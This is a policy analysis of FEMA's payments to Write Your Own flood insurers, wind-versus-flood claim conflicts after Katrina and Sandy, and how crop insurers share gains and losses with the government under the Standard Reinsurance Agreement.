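According to FEMA's comparison in the notice, the companies' reported commissions and operating costs averaged 25.3 percent of premium between 2013 and 2017, while the expense allowance FEMA paid them averaged 30.8 percent. The gap narrowed over the period from 7.0 percentage points to 3.7 because reported costs rose.

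FEMA did not trust the reported costs enough to use them alone. One of its options was credibility weighting, which combines two estimates and gives more weight to the more reliable one. FEMA suggested starting with a weight of 25 percent on reported flood costs and 75 percent on the existing formula:

0.25 × 25.3% + 0.75 × 30% = 28.8%

On a $1,000 premium, the company would have kept $288 instead of $300. FEMA estimated that this reduction would have saved $36.63 million in fiscal 2019. The agency would have given flood costs more weight as the data improved, and giving them full weight would have saved about four times as much.

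None of this has happened. By February 2021, FEMA had reviewed the comments and decided to reassess its whole approach. It commissioned a study of the expense data, finished reviewing the study in September 2023, and by March 2024 had set up staff workgroups to design a new method. GAO reported that, as of July 2025, FEMA had suspended the workgroups' efforts to understand the companies' costs and profits. GAO still listed its 2016 recommendation as open.

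The current Arrangement, for fiscal 2027, still bases the operating allowance on figures for the same five lines of insurance. In fiscal 2026, FEMA began taking these figures from NAIC instead of A.M. Best, an insurance rating agency. The switch was not the reform GAO wanted, because A.M. Best had already taken its figures from NAIC and they still cover insurance other than flood. More than thirteen years after the deadline, FEMA has not adopted a method based on actual flood costs.

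Even without a new rule, FEMA could compare its payments under the existing formula with the companies' costs and profits every year, as GAO has pointed out. FEMA would then at least know how much it was overpaying.

### The case for the present system

FEMA's strongest defense is that the expense data are unreliable, and GAO's 2016 audit supports this. In the audit's corrected figures, commissions and operating costs were 27.3 percent of premium in 2014, whereas FEMA calculated 24.7 percent from the uncorrected reports. The samples differed, but the comparison suggests that the 25.3 percent average in the 2019 notice is too low. If FEMA had cut the allowance to that level, many companies could have lost money on flood insurance.

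But the companies prepare these data themselves, and poor data help preserve a formula that pays most of them more than their costs. After the 2009 audit, FEMA visited four companies and found the visits helpful, but then decided it did not have the resources to visit the rest. In 2016 it announced plans to make companies vouch for the accuracy of the flood figures they send to NAIC. FEMA could also reduce the allowance of any company whose reports fail an audit.

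To be ready for catastrophes, the companies also have to keep trained claims staff and contracts with adjusters through years in which few houses flood. GAO's 2009 audit contains some evidence of what this costs. In 2007, after the hurricane claims had mostly passed, the six companies spent 24 percent more on handling claims than they were paid for it, although differences in the timing of costs and payments affected the figure. The present formula deals with this partly by paying 0.9 percent of premium every year, whether or not there are floods.

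That formula still seems to pay more than enough over time. According to FEMA's 2019 notice, payments for processing and adjusting claims averaged 6.7 percent of paid claims between 2013 and 2017, while the companies reported costs of about 5.3 percent. In 2014, one of the quietest years, the companies reported costs of 10.4 percent and FEMA paid 9.6 percent, although FEMA describes reported costs as consistently lower than its payments. A shortfall in a quiet year fits the companies' argument.

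The remaining argument is that companies would leave if FEMA paid them less. They told GAO that they valued the predictability of the current terms, and some complained that recent laws had imposed large costs that FEMA did not reimburse. FEMA originally set the claims-processing rate at 3.3 percent because it thought too few companies would participate for less.

The number of participating companies still fell from about 90 in 2008 to about 75 in 2016 and 47 in April 2025, even though FEMA made only small cuts to the expense allowance in that time. Mergers may account for some of the decline. The present formula has not stopped companies from leaving, but this does not show that FEMA could safely pay less.

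A uniform cut would affect companies differently. The ten companies in the 2016 audit had an average profit of 5.2 percent of premium, but the least profitable made 0.8 percent. A cut of two percentage points would have left the average company with a reasonable profit but pushed the least profitable into a loss. GAO therefore recommended in 2016 that FEMA take differences between companies into account, and FEMA agreed.

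### Paying costs or taking bids

If FEMA paid each company its actual costs, it would not have to guess at the company's profit, but the company would have no reason to save money. A company that knew FEMA would reimburse its commissions could offer agents 20 percent, and its rivals would have to match it.

The program already uses cost-based pay when it refunds companies for engineers, lawyers and other special claims expenses. In 2015 these refunds came to less than half a percent of claims. FEMA staff still review every request to check that the price is fair and the expense was necessary, and several employees work specifically on refunds of legal costs. In March 2015, FEMA began requiring companies to get approval before spending anything on outside experts. Extending this kind of review to all the costs of 47 companies, some of which buy services from their own affiliates, would be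 a large job.

The law may not require company-by-company refunds. FEMA could instead pay every company the program's average flood cost, as in its 2019 option. Each company's spending would then have little effect on its own pay, so it would still benefit from being efficient. But the average would include the high commissions that companies already pay to compete, so FEMA would need to cap commissions or exclude the excess from the average.

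Competitive bidding would avoid some of these problems, because FEMA would not need to know a company's costs if several companies competed to do the work for less. FEMA already hires its direct servicing agent this way, under a mostly fixed-price contract. When GAO described the arrangement in 2016, the contractor charged a flat price for each type of policy, regardless of the premium. A contractor paid this way earns nothing extra when FEMA raises a homeowner's rate.

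GAO considered three ways of extending competitive bidding to the rest of the program. FEMA could hire one or more insurers, hire a single vendor to do everything, or hire several vendors to service the policies while insurers went on selling them. Most insurers said they did not want to become federal contractors, because of the regulations that would follow. They had joined the program on the understanding that the Arrangement was not an ordinary federal contract. A single vendor might be cheaper, but it would push out nearly all the insurers and their agent networks. Experts also told GAO that the contractor that ran the program in the early 1980s had failed because it lacked insurance experience.

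Hiring several vendors looks the most practical. All ten companies in the 2016 audit already used vendors to some extent, so FEMA could use bids to set the price of work that specialist firms were already doing. It would also have far fewer contractors to oversee. Vendors and trade groups were more open to the idea than insurers, who would lose the freedom to choose their own subcontractors.

If FEMA paid insurers a fixed price per policy and per claim, they would no longer earn more from higher premiums or larger claims. But they would make more profit by spending less time on each file, and the lowest bidder may be the one that plans to check the least. FEMA would have to set accuracy standards, test samples of the work, and tie part of the payment to the results.

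## Conflicts of interest in handling flood claims

FEMA's payment formula gives a WYO company little reason to care whether a flood claim is accurate. After a hurricane, the company may have a strong reason to attribute wind damage to flooding, because it often insures the same house against wind. Homeowners policies generally exclude flood damage, so the company decides how much of the damage it will pay for and how much the government will. GAO's *National Flood Insurance Program* (2007) called this an "inherent conflict of interest". The program didn't track how often the conflict arose, but a FEMA official told GAO that the same company probably issued both policies in most cases.

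### One loss, two policies

Suppose a hurricane does $200,000 of damage to a house, partly through wind and partly through seawater pushed ashore. The owner bought wind and flood policies from the same company. One adjuster might attribute three-quarters of the damage to wind, and another might attribute three-quarters to flood. The table uses FEMA's claims-processing rate of 1.5 percent and ignores deductibles and adjusters' fees.

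| | Mostly wind | Mostly flood | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company pays on its wind policy | $150,000 | $50,000 | -$100,000 |
| Government pays on the flood policy | $50,000 | $150,000 | +$100,000 |
| Government pays the company for processing | $750 | $2,250 | +$1,500 |
| Company's net cost | $149,250 | $47,750 | -$101,500 |
| Government's total cost | $50,750 | $152,250 | +$101,500 |
| Owner receives | $200,000 | $200,000 | none |

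The second split leaves the company $101,500 better off. The government pays that much more, using flood premiums and borrowing from the Treasury if they fall short. A company that sold only the flood policy would gain just the $1,500.

The owner receives the same amount either way, so has no financial reason to object. This changes when the loss is large, because the flood program pays no more than $250,000 for a building and nothing for living expenses. In GAO's example of a badly damaged $450,000 house, the owner may not be able to rebuild if the adjuster attributes all the damage to flooding, but the homeowners policy may cover the whole loss if the adjuster attributes it to wind. Owners are therefore most likely to challenge the split after the worst losses, and a smaller shift could easily go unnoticed.

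Some private policies increase the conflict of interest with an anti-concurrent causation clause, which excludes damage that a flood helped cause, even if wind also contributed. Where a court enforces the clause, a company that finds that floodwater helped destroy a wall may owe nothing for the wall.

A federal AI program could create the same conflict. If an insurer sold a developer private coverage for one kind of harm and handled federal claims for another, its finding about the cause of a loss would determine whether it or the government paid.

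### Hurricane Katrina and the missing wind data

By August 2007, the flood program had paid more than $15.7 billion in claims from Hurricane Katrina. Critics in Congress accused insurers of blaming flooding for damage that their own windstorm policies should have covered, according to PropertyCasualty360's *GAO Says Congress Should Okay Flood Claims Inquiry* (2008). GAO found that FEMA lacked the information to tell whether this was true.

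FEMA's claims database recorded only the damage that companies attributed to flooding, and its cause-of-loss field had no option for wind. FEMA's contractors also could not see the instructions that companies gave adjusters for telling wind damage from flood damage. When GAO asked some companies and adjusting firms for these instructions, they refused, citing proprietary concerns and lawsuits.

FEMA had reinspected some of the damaged houses, and GAO read 740 of the reinspection files from Hurricanes Katrina and Rita. About two-thirds neither stated whether flooding alone had caused the damage nor contained enough evidence to determine this. Another 26 percent attributed the damage to flooding alone, and 8 percent to both flooding and wind. The files in that last group did not show how much of the damage the wind had caused.

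GAO asked Congress to consider giving FEMA clear authority to obtain companies' wind claims and the instructions given to adjusters for houses that both wind and water had probably damaged. FEMA said it didn't need this authority and that using it would be expensive. It argued that adjusters list flood damage room by room rather than dividing a total between two causes, and that an experienced examiner can see from the photographs whether an estimate includes damage above the water line. FEMA added that neither GAO nor the inspector general of FEMA's department had found evidence that the program paid more than it owed.

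The argument about photographs is reasonable for a house that is still standing, but much weaker when the storm has left only a foundation. In those cases, FEMA said, the flood program paid unless there was evidence against a storm surge. FEMA had also let adjusters settle some claims without visiting the property. The lack of evidence of overpayment is not very reassuring either, because FEMA did not collect the data that would have revealed it. But GAO showed only that FEMA could not rule out that companies had shifted their losses to the government.

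### The Rigsby case

Two former claims adjusters, Cori and Kerri Rigsby, offered more direct evidence. They had worked for a contractor to State Farm, which sold both kinds of policy. In April 2006 they sued State Farm under the False Claims Act, which lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf over false claims for federal money.

The Rigsbys alleged that State Farm told adjusters to "misclassify" wind damage as flood damage, according to JURIST's *Supreme Court upholds Hurricane Katrina fraud ruling against State Farm* (2016). They also said State Farm used a shortcut program to estimate losses where FEMA required a line-by-line estimate, according to Midpage's *United States Ex Rel. Rigsby v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Co*. The government declined to join the case, according to Justia's *State Farm Fire & Casualty Co. v. United States ex rel. Rigsby* (2016).

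The trial covered a single test claim, on which the jury found that State Farm had committed fraud. The National Whistleblower Center, which supported the Rigsbys in the Supreme Court, puts the penalty at $758,000 in *State Farm Fire and Casualty Company v. U.S. ex rel. Rigsby*. The verdict is good evidence that an insurer with this conflict cheated the government at least once, despite FEMA's confidence in its controls. The jury did not decide the Rigsbys' broader allegation that State Farm had misclassified damage on a large scale.

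A complaint under the False Claims Act must stay secret at first, and State Farm argued before the Supreme Court that a breach of this secrecy should end the case. The court ruled 8-0 in December 2016 that a breach does not require dismissal, according to SCOTUSblog's *State Farm Fire and Casualty Co. v. United States ex rel. Rigsby*. Judges may still dismiss a case for that reason, as Ropes & Gray's *Supreme Court Rejects Dismissal Requirement for FCA Seal Violations* (2016) notes. The ruling left the fraud verdict in place, but the justices did not decide whether wind or water had damaged the house.

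### Hurricane Sandy and the altered reports

After Hurricane Sandy in October 2012, homeowners accused WYO companies of paying out too little of the government's money. They had filed 144,540 flood claims and received $8.2 billion, according to *Unsupported Payments Made to Policyholders Who Participated in the Hurricane Sandy Claims* (DHS OIG, 2018), an audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general. Schwartz (2017) reported in *Millions More Paid To Superstorm Sandy Victims After Fraud Claims* that more than 1,600 homeowners sued. Many of these disputes were about whether the flood had damaged a house's structure or the damage was already there.

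Caruso and Kunzelman describe the best-documented case in *Insurers accused of rigging Sandy flood claims with slanted reports*. In December 2012, an engineer from U.S. Forensic inspected a house in Long Beach, New York, that Wright National Flood Insurance covered, and concluded that the flood had partly collapsed the foundation. A manager who had never visited the house rewrote the report to blame long-term settling of the ground, and Wright denied most of the claim. The owners learned of the change only because the engineer brought his first draft to a second inspection, where they photographed it.

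U.S. Forensic said the first draft contained gross errors. After hearings, Magistrate Judge Gary Brown called the revisions "baseless" and sanctioned Wright and its lawyers, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Citing startling findings judge in Superstorm Sandy cases sanctions insurer expands discovery* (2014). JLC's *Federal Judge Upholds Penalty on Sandy Flood Insurance Company Lawyers* reported that a district judge upheld the order in full.

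Nobody has established how many homeowners lost money this way. Brown thought the practice might be widespread, and homeowners' lawyers later said they had found more than 500 altered reports, according to ABA Journal's *Were Hurricane Sandy damage reports altered to reduce payments to homeowners*. But altered reports were not necessarily dishonest. Several engineers told Caruso and Kunzelman that they had changed their reports only when they agreed with the suggestions, and one said that many of the changes to his were grammatical.

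Another engineering firm, HiRise, faced criminal charges. Newsday's *Matthew Pappalardo pleads guilty in Sandy-related scheme* reported that a former employee admitted practicing engineering without a license and having a report changed without the engineer's knowledge. HiRise pleaded guilty to a low-level solicitation offense, agreed to pay $225,000 and accepted a permanent ban from flood program work. The employee's lawyer insisted that the reports "were edited to get the facts right", according to Newsday's *Queens man gets probation, fine in Sandy engineer reports case*. In their pleas, neither the firm nor the former employee admitted to a scheme to underpay homeowners.

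The government paid most of the cost of defending the lawsuits. When Brown told insurers in all the Sandy cases to hand over draft engineering reports, FEMA and the companies filed more than 100 motions asking the court to reconsider. A panel of judges in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York rejected most of their arguments in *In re Hurricane Sandy Cases* (2014), and pointed out that an order from February 2014 had already required the drafts. The companies' lawyers had apparently not read that order when they filed their objections "at taxpayer expense".

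FEMA shares the blame for this. Wright's lawyers told the court that FEMA's lawyers had explicitly agreed to Wright's defenses in the Long Beach case. By late 2014, FEMA had spent $12.4 million on Sandy flood litigation, and its administrator worried that some cases might cost more to fight than to settle.

### What the reopened claims show

FEMA began settling about 2,000 lawsuits in March 2015. Two months later it offered to review the claims of roughly 142,000 other policyholders, and 19,464 of them made eligible requests. By December 2017, FEMA had closed 14,751 of these claims, or 76 percent, with an additional payment, and had offered $270 million in all. The review had cost more than $196 million, against an initial estimate of $37 million, so FEMA spent about 73 cents on administration for every extra dollar it offered.

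DHS OIG found that many of the extra payments were unjustified, so these figures may overstate how common underpayment was. In a sample of 50 reviewed claims, 43 lacked complete supporting documents. In nine claims the reviewers had added sales tax a second time, and in seven they had paid for items that the original claim already covered. FEMA had also told the reviewers to use repair prices from January 2013, which included the highest rates after the storm, regardless of what the owners had spent.

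FEMA had earlier tested the payment accuracy of 91 claims that it later reopened, and had found one underpayment, of $1,260. After the claims were reopened, reviewers paid 78 of the policyholders another $2.1 million in total.

The inspector general thought FEMA should have relied on its earlier tests, but those tests may have missed the problem that caused the scandal. FEMA told the court that neither it nor the companies had direct access to draft engineering reports, so someone who checked a claim against an altered report would probably have found the denial correct. The audit also left out the claims that FEMA settled in litigation, which probably included many of the worst disputes. The $270 million almost certainly overstates how much the companies underpaid the homeowners in the review, but the earlier tests probably understate it.

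### Why underpay with someone else's money?

Wright's president, Neal Conolly, said in United Policyholders' *Hurricane Sandy victims say damage reports were altered* that the company had no incentive to deny valid claims. He pointed out that its fee was 1.5 percent of total damages, so a larger payment would have earned it more.

But a company can also lose money by approving a claim. Suppose an adjuster is unsure whether a flood caused $50,000 of damage to a foundation. If the company pays the claim, it earns another $750, but it loses $50,000 if FEMA later decides the damage was not covered and makes it repay the money. On average, the company loses money by approving the claim if the chance of having to repay exceeds $750 ÷ $50,000, or 1.5 percent. If the company refuses and the owner sues, the government pays most of the legal bill.

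At the time of the Sandy disputes, FEMA could penalize an insurer for paying an invalid claim but had no financial penalty for underpaying. Caruso and Kunzelman quote training materials that two lead lawyers for the flood insurers wrote for court-appointed mediators. The lawyers wrote that it was "safer" for an insurer to let a court decide than to agree to a settlement that violated FEMA's interpretation of its rules. They said the threat of an audit would keep insurers from settling unless homeowners could document additional covered damage.

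FEMA's penalties between 2011 and 2014 came to only $742,000, less than one cent for every $100 that the program paid on Sandy claims alone. The risk of a penalty on a routine claim was therefore much too low to outweigh the fee. The risk was presumably higher for a doubtful claim, and a cautious claims manager may have worried about it more than the averages justified. Fear of an audit could plausibly explain some of the denials, especially given what the insurers' own lawyers wrote, but there is no direct evidence that it caused the altered reports.

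Homeowners' lawyers suggested that insurers fought flood claims out of habit, because they fight claims on their own policies. Another theory was that the insurers wanted to protect a financially weak program that paid them fees.

The pressure to sound certain may also have distorted the reports. HiRise told at least one inspector that its clients would reject conclusions with words like "likely" or "may have". An engineer who couldn't tell whether a crack was old or new still had to choose, and a company that feared an audit would probably have considered "old" the safer answer.

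### Appeals, reinspections and legal costs

When a homeowner appeals, FEMA's current Arrangement lets the company ask a claims examiner who was not involved in the original decision to review the file and overturn the denial. The Sandy cases showed that an appeal that relies on the company's file may repeat the company's mistake. Two homeowners who had already appealed to FEMA and lost presented evidence that the engineer named as the author of their damage reports had never inspected their houses.

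After GAO criticized FEMA's reinspections in 2006, FEMA began randomly selecting which claims to reinspect. After Hurricane Sandy, it added checks on claims before insurers closed the files and made the final payments. In 2017 it checked at least one claim from every adjuster working on Hurricanes Harvey and Irma, according to Schwartz. An early check is more useful than one made months later because the damage is still visible.

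These checks may not show FEMA what the company decided about wind damage. The fiscal 2026 Arrangement gave FEMA access to claim records for federal flood policies and to any company records "pertinent to this Arrangement." It did not specifically mention wind claims on the same house, which GAO had wanted FEMA to be able to see.

The Arrangement also limits the government's generosity in court. FEMA's exclusions go beyond agents' negligence, reckless disregard and unanswered lawsuits. It also refuses to cover legal costs or judgments when:

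- the company acted far outside the Arrangement in some other way
- the company submitted inaccurate, false or fraudulent requests for legal expenses
- the company broke the rules in FEMA's litigation manual
- the costs arose after a regulator or court left the company unable to do its job, except for the cost of asking courts to pause its cases
- the company's interests diverge from FEMA's, including on legal strategy or settlement
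- the company took too long to move a case from state court to federal court.

FEMA added the last of these in fiscal 2026 and extended the exclusion for agents' negligence to brokers.

The exclusion for diverging interests could matter most in wind and flood disputes. If a company defended a flood finding mainly to protect its own wind policy, FEMA could refuse to pay. But it may also discourage a company from settling with a homeowner when FEMA wants to fight. The exclusion would probably not have stopped Wright's defense in the Long Beach case if, as Wright said, FEMA's lawyers agreed to it. FEMA would have needed to rely on another exclusion, such as the one for reckless disregard.

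### How much do disaster conditions explain?

Insurers and engineers have blamed many of the disputes on the difficulty of the work and on federal rules. There is good evidence for this. After Katrina, adjusters often reached houses several weeks late, and crews clearing debris had sometimes disturbed the evidence by then. There were too few adjusters, and the worst-hit states waived their usual licensing and training requirements. Even honest adjusters would have made many mistakes in these conditions.

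But honest mistakes should favor the government about as often as they favor the company. Comparing wind and flood payments on the same houses could show whether the errors mostly favored one side, but FEMA did not collect the data needed to do this. Disaster conditions also do not excuse the claim in the Rigsby case, because the jury considered the evidence and still found fraud.

Federal rules explain some of the complaints after Sandy. The flood policy covers only 18 kinds of items in a basement, and an owner who wants more money has to document the loss. DHS OIG found that many policyholders in its sample would have received nothing extra if the reviewers had followed the rules that apply to insurers. Some engineers also said the storm had exposed old damage unknown to the owners, and one complained of widespread fraud by claimants.

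These explanations do not account for the Long Beach case. No federal rule required a manager who had not seen the house to reverse the engineer's conclusion, and the rush after the storm does not explain why the insurer, Wright, had still not produced the first draft in late 2014. FEMA's flood insurance director, Roy Wright, told Schwartz's program, *Frontline*, that many engineering reports were sound, but that he had also seen reports in which engineers described and photographed damage and then concluded there was none. He called this "shoddy, sloppy work".

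## How crop insurers share gains and losses with the government

Unlike a WYO company, a crop insurer can lose its own money in a disaster such as a drought. The loss depends on a calculation in the SRA and can be much smaller than the company's retained share suggests. A company that keeps 20 percent of a policy may pay less than 2 percent of the cost of an inflated claim it approves.

The terms below come from the Federal Crop Insurance Corporation's contract for the 2027 reinsurance year, which runs from July 2026 through June 2027. They cover only premiums and claims. The government pays the companies' expense subsidy separately, not out of premiums, as the Congressional Research Service explains.

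### Choosing a fund for each policy

A crop insurer cannot turn away farmers on whom it expects to lose money, so the SRA lets it pass most of the risk on those farms to the government. The SRA does this through two "funds", accounting categories that determine how the insurer and the government split gains and losses.

The company can place a policy in the Assigned Risk Fund, where it keeps 20 percent of the premium and claims and passes 80 percent to the Corporation. All other policies go automatically into the Commercial Fund. In each state, the company chooses to keep between 35 and 100 percent of its Commercial Fund business, in steps of five percentage points.

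It makes these two choices at different times. The company sets its Commercial Fund percentage for each state in the yearly plan it submits for government approval. The plan for 2027 was due on April 1, 2026, according to the Risk Management Agency's *2026/2027 Standard Reinsurance Agreement (SRA) and 2027 Livestock Price Reinsurance Agreement (LPRA)*. If the following winter is dry, the company can't simply decide to keep less. The Corporation will not approve a change that materially increases its own risk unless government actions have substantially raised the company's risk of a loss.

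The company chooses a fund for each policy much later, generally about 30 days after the deadline for farmers to buy cover. The Congressional Research Service gave the farmers' deadline as March 15 for most corn policies in 2010, which would put the company's in mid-April. By then the company knows the farm's yield history and perhaps how dry the soil is, but it doesn't know what the summer weather will be.

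The Assigned Risk Fund can hold no more than 75 percent of a company's premium in a state. If the company goes over the limit, the Corporation moves the excess to the Commercial Fund.

The Corporation also limits how much insurance each company can sell. If a company exceeds its limit, the Corporation can take a proportional share of the company's gain or loss and charge it 5 percent of the excess premium. For example, a company allowed to sell $100 million in premium that sold $110 million could give up one-eleventh of its gain or loss and pay $500,000. The charge goes toward a fund that covers the cost of running a company's crop business if the company fails.

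### From the loss ratio to the company's share

The SRA then divides the retained business again, on terms that depend partly on the state. Group 1 is Illinois, Indiana, Iowa, Minnesota and Nebraska, which have traditionally been the most profitable states for the companies, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Crop Insurance and Private Sector Delivery*. Group 2 has 28 states, including Texas, Kansas and California. Group 3 has the other 17, mostly in the Northeast and the Mountain West.

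For each fund in each state, the company's share of the gain or loss depends on the loss ratio.

| Part of the loss ratio | Assigned Risk Fund, all states | Commercial Fund, Group 1 | Commercial Fund, Groups 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain, below 50% | 3% | 5% | 5% |
| Gain, 50% to 65% | 13.5% | 40% | 40% |
| Gain, 65% to 100% | 22.5% | 75% | 97.5% |
| Loss, 100% to 160% | 7.5% | 65% | 42.5% |
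| Loss, 160% to 220% | 6% | 45% | 20% |
| Loss, 220% to 500% | 3% | 10% | 5% |
| Loss, above 500% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These bands work like income tax brackets. If a company's Commercial Fund in Iowa has a loss ratio of 170 percent, the company pays 65 percent of the first 60 points of loss and 45 percent of the last 10. The government pays the rest. It also pays all losses above a loss ratio of 500 percent.

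Finally, the company adds up its results for both funds in every state and passes 6.5 percent of the total to the government. This last step, the net book quota share, applies to both gains and losses. The whole calculation is:

Company's gain or loss = 0.935 × the sum, over every fund in every state, of r × P × (s₁w₁ + s₂w₂ + s₃w₃)

- P is the premium in the fund.
- r is the share of the fund that the company keeps, such as 0.20 in the Assigned Risk Fund.
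- w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the parts of the loss ratio that fall in each band, counting outward from 100 percent. They are positive for gains and negative for losses.
- s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the company's shares in those bands, from the table.
- 0.935 is what remains after the 6.5 percent quota share.

If the government makes money on the quota share across all companies, it gives some back. It returns 1.5 percent of the industry's combined gains, divided among companies by how much business each does in Group 3, where farming is often too small to attract many insurers. If the industry gained $2 billion, the government would take $130 million and return $30 million. A company with a tenth of the Group 3 business would get $3 million.

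Companies owe underwriting losses monthly, but the government pays gains at an annual settlement. For the 2027 reinsurance year, that settlement begins in October 2028.

### $100 million of premium in Iowa

Suppose a company has $100 million of premium in Iowa, all in the Commercial Fund, and has chosen to keep 100 percent of it. After a severe drought, farmers claim $250 million, so the loss ratio is 250 percent and the total loss is $150 million.

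The company pays 65 percent of the first $60 million of loss, or $39 million, 45 percent of the next $60 million, or $27 million, and 10 percent of the last $30 million, or $3 million. The total is $69 million, which the quota share reduces to $64.5 million. The government pays the other $85.5 million.

The table repeats the calculation for four loss ratios. It also shows the result if the company keeps only the minimum in the Commercial Fund, or if the same policies are in the Assigned Risk Fund. All figures are in millions of dollars.

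| Loss ratio | Total | Assigned Risk: company | Assigned Risk: government | Commercial, 35% kept: company | Commercial, 35% kept: government | Commercial, 100% kept: company | Commercial, 100% kept: government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +40.0 | +1.6 | +38.4 | +9.2 | +30.8 | +26.4 | +13.6 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 150% | -50.0 | -0.7 | -49.3 | -10.6 | -39.4 | -30.4 | -19.6 |
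| 250% | -150.0 | -1.7 | -148.3 | -22.6 | -127.4 | -64.5 | -85.5 |

The government also pays much of the premium, so its gains in the table are not profits for taxpayers. At the 2026 national average of 69 percent, it would have paid $69 million of the $100 million in premium.

A company can put at most 75 percent of its Iowa premium in the Assigned Risk Fund, so it would need at least $133 million of premium in the state to put $100 million there. A company with $100 million in total could put $75 million in that fund and the remaining $25 million in the other fund, where it could keep 35 percent. If both funds had a loss ratio of 250 percent, the company would lose about $6.9 million, less than 5 percent of the total loss.

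In practice, companies keep much more than the minimum. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, they retained between 77 and 80 percent of all premium each year from 2011 to 2015. They can keep only 20 percent in the Assigned Risk Fund, so they must have kept more than 77 percent in the Commercial Fund on average. The last two columns are therefore closer to normal practice for the Commercial Fund than the columns for the 35 percent minimum.

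The terms outside Group 1 are more favorable to the company. With $100 million of fully retained Commercial Fund business in Texas, it would gain $33.8 million at a loss ratio of 60 percent, lose $19.9 million at 150 percent, and lose $36.5 million at 250 percent.

A company can also make a net gain when premiums only just cover claims over several years. Suppose the Texas business has a loss ratio of 70 percent one year and 130 percent the next. Total claims equal total premiums, but the company gains $27.3 million in the first year and loses only $11.9 million in the second. The government pays the $15.4 million difference. In Iowa, where the shares of gains and losses are closer, the difference would be $2.8 million. The program deliberately favors companies in this way because it compensates them partly through a positive expected return for sharing the risk.

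### What a careless claim costs the company

How much a company saves by checking claims depends on its share of an additional dollar of claims, which the table of total gains and losses does not directly show. Suppose poor claims work adds $10 million to the cost of the company's $100 million of Iowa business, and nobody discovers the error.

| Rise in the loss ratio | Cost in the Assigned Risk Fund | Cost in the Commercial Fund, 35% kept | Cost in the Commercial Fund, 100% kept |
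|---|---|---|---|
| From 80% to 90% | $421,000 | $2.5 million | $7.0 million |
| From 120% to 130% | $140,000 | $2.1 million | $6.1 million |
| From 250% to 260% | $56,000 | $327,000 | $935,000 |

With an ordinary retained share of 20 percent, the company would lose $2 million. In the Assigned Risk Fund, it would lose at most $421,000, because the SRA applies the bands and the quota share after the 20 percent retention. That fund holds the policies the company considers most likely to produce claims. Checking may matter most for these policies, but the company has the least financial reason to check them.

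The company's stake also shrinks in a disaster. Even if it keeps all of its Commercial Fund business, it pays only about 9 cents of each extra dollar of losses once the loss ratio passes 220 percent. A drought that bad would give adjusters many more claims to inspect, and the government would pay for most of their mistakes. The company would still have to return any overpayment that someone found, so the Corporation's own checks matter more as the company's share of losses falls.

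The difference between the funds gives companies a much stronger reason to study farms before choosing a fund. In a fairly good year for the rest of a company's Iowa business, a farm with a premium of $10,000 and expected claims of $13,000 would cost the company about $2,100 in a fully retained Commercial Fund. The same farm would cost it $42 in an Assigned Risk Fund with a loss ratio of 120 percent. A farm with the same premium but expected claims of $8,000 would earn the company about $1,400 in the Commercial Fund and $28 in the Assigned Risk Fund.

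This is adverse selection that the government has agreed to, so that farmers on risky land can still buy insurance.

### Why the government takes the extreme losses

House fires mostly happen one at a time, so an insurer with many customers can predict its yearly claims fairly well. But a drought damages thousands of farms in the same season, so selling more policies in the same region does little to spread the risk.

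Policies in the Assigned Risk Fund usually have a higher loss ratio than those in the Commercial Fund, but in the 2012 drought the Commercial Fund's ratio was 164 percent and the Assigned Risk Fund's was 128 percent. The Corn Belt farms that companies had considered their best risks all had a bad year together. Underwriting losses totaled $6.3 billion, of which the companies paid $1.3 billion and the government $5 billion. In 2009, when the program had an underwriting gain of $3.7 billion, the companies received $2.3 billion of it. The contract changed between those years, but both results fit the worked example, in which companies take most of an ordinary gain and a much smaller part of a very large loss.

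Crop insurers also have fewer ways to recover from a disaster than other insurers. A homeowners insurer can raise its prices after a bad year or stop renewing policies in dangerous places. Crop insurers told the government during the 2010 negotiations that they could do neither, because RMA sets the premiums and coverage. Companies were reluctant to share much of the risk in the program's early years for similar reasons. The present system of funds dates from the 1992 agreement.

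Sharing losses with the government also reduces the capital a crop insurer needs. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Reinsurance Agreement* (2018) requires an insurer's surplus (its assets minus what it owes) to be at least twice its maximum possible underwriting loss. Under the SRA's formula, a company could lose at most $87.9 million on $100 million of fully retained Commercial Fund premium in Iowa, so it would need $175.8 million of surplus if the Corporation used that figure. Without the bands and the quota share, a loss ratio of 500 percent would cost the company $400 million, and it would need $800 million of surplus for the same policies. Few companies would want to hold that much surplus for $100 million of premium.

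Calculating losses state by state protects companies further. Suppose a company keeps all of its Commercial Fund business, with $100 million of premium in Iowa and $100 million in Illinois. Drought pushes Iowa's loss ratio to 250 percent, while Illinois has a good year at 60 percent. Before the quota share, the company loses $69 million in Iowa and gains $28.25 million in Illinois. After the quota share, its net loss is $38.1 million. If the SRA combined the two states before applying the bands, the loss ratio would be 155 percent and the company would lose $66.9 million after the quota share.

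In return for this protection, the government keeps 95 percent or more of any gain below a loss ratio of 50 percent, so a bumper harvest helps to pay for a disaster. But these extreme gains may not arrive, whereas companies can count on the government's help with extreme losses.

### What changed in 2011

Most of these terms come from an agreement that companies signed in July 2010, which took effect for the 2011 reinsurance year. Before then there were three funds. Companies had to keep at least 35 percent of the Developmental Fund, which held mostly medium-risk policies and pilot programs, and at least 50 percent of the Commercial Fund. The minimum for the Assigned Risk Fund varied by state instead of being 20 percent everywhere.

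The 2011 agreement removed the Developmental Fund, which held only about 10 percent of premium in 2008. It also lowered the minimum for the Commercial Fund. Under the 2010 contract, a company had to keep at least 35 percent of its business overall. Today, a company that used both funds to the limit in every state would keep less than 24 percent, although the industry actually keeps more than three times that share.

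The more important change was to divide the states into groups. RMA wanted companies to compete for business in riskier states, so the new terms gave them more of the gains and less of the losses there. It also wanted a larger share of the gains in the Corn Belt, where companies had been doing well. The industry had itself proposed separate terms for the same five Corn Belt states during the negotiations, so the two sides disagreed more about the amount of money than about the structure.

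RMA's first draft would also have put every company's riskiest policies into one national fund, with each company sharing in the results according to its share of total premiums. RMA expected a national fund to have steadier losses than separate state funds, but each company would have had to help pay for other companies' bad policies and would have had less reason to manage its own carefully. A company with a tenth of the premiums would have borne only a tenth of the companies' share of losses from its own mistakes. RMA dropped the national fund in its second draft and returned to separate funds for each company and state in the final agreement, which preserved the protection against a disaster in a single state.

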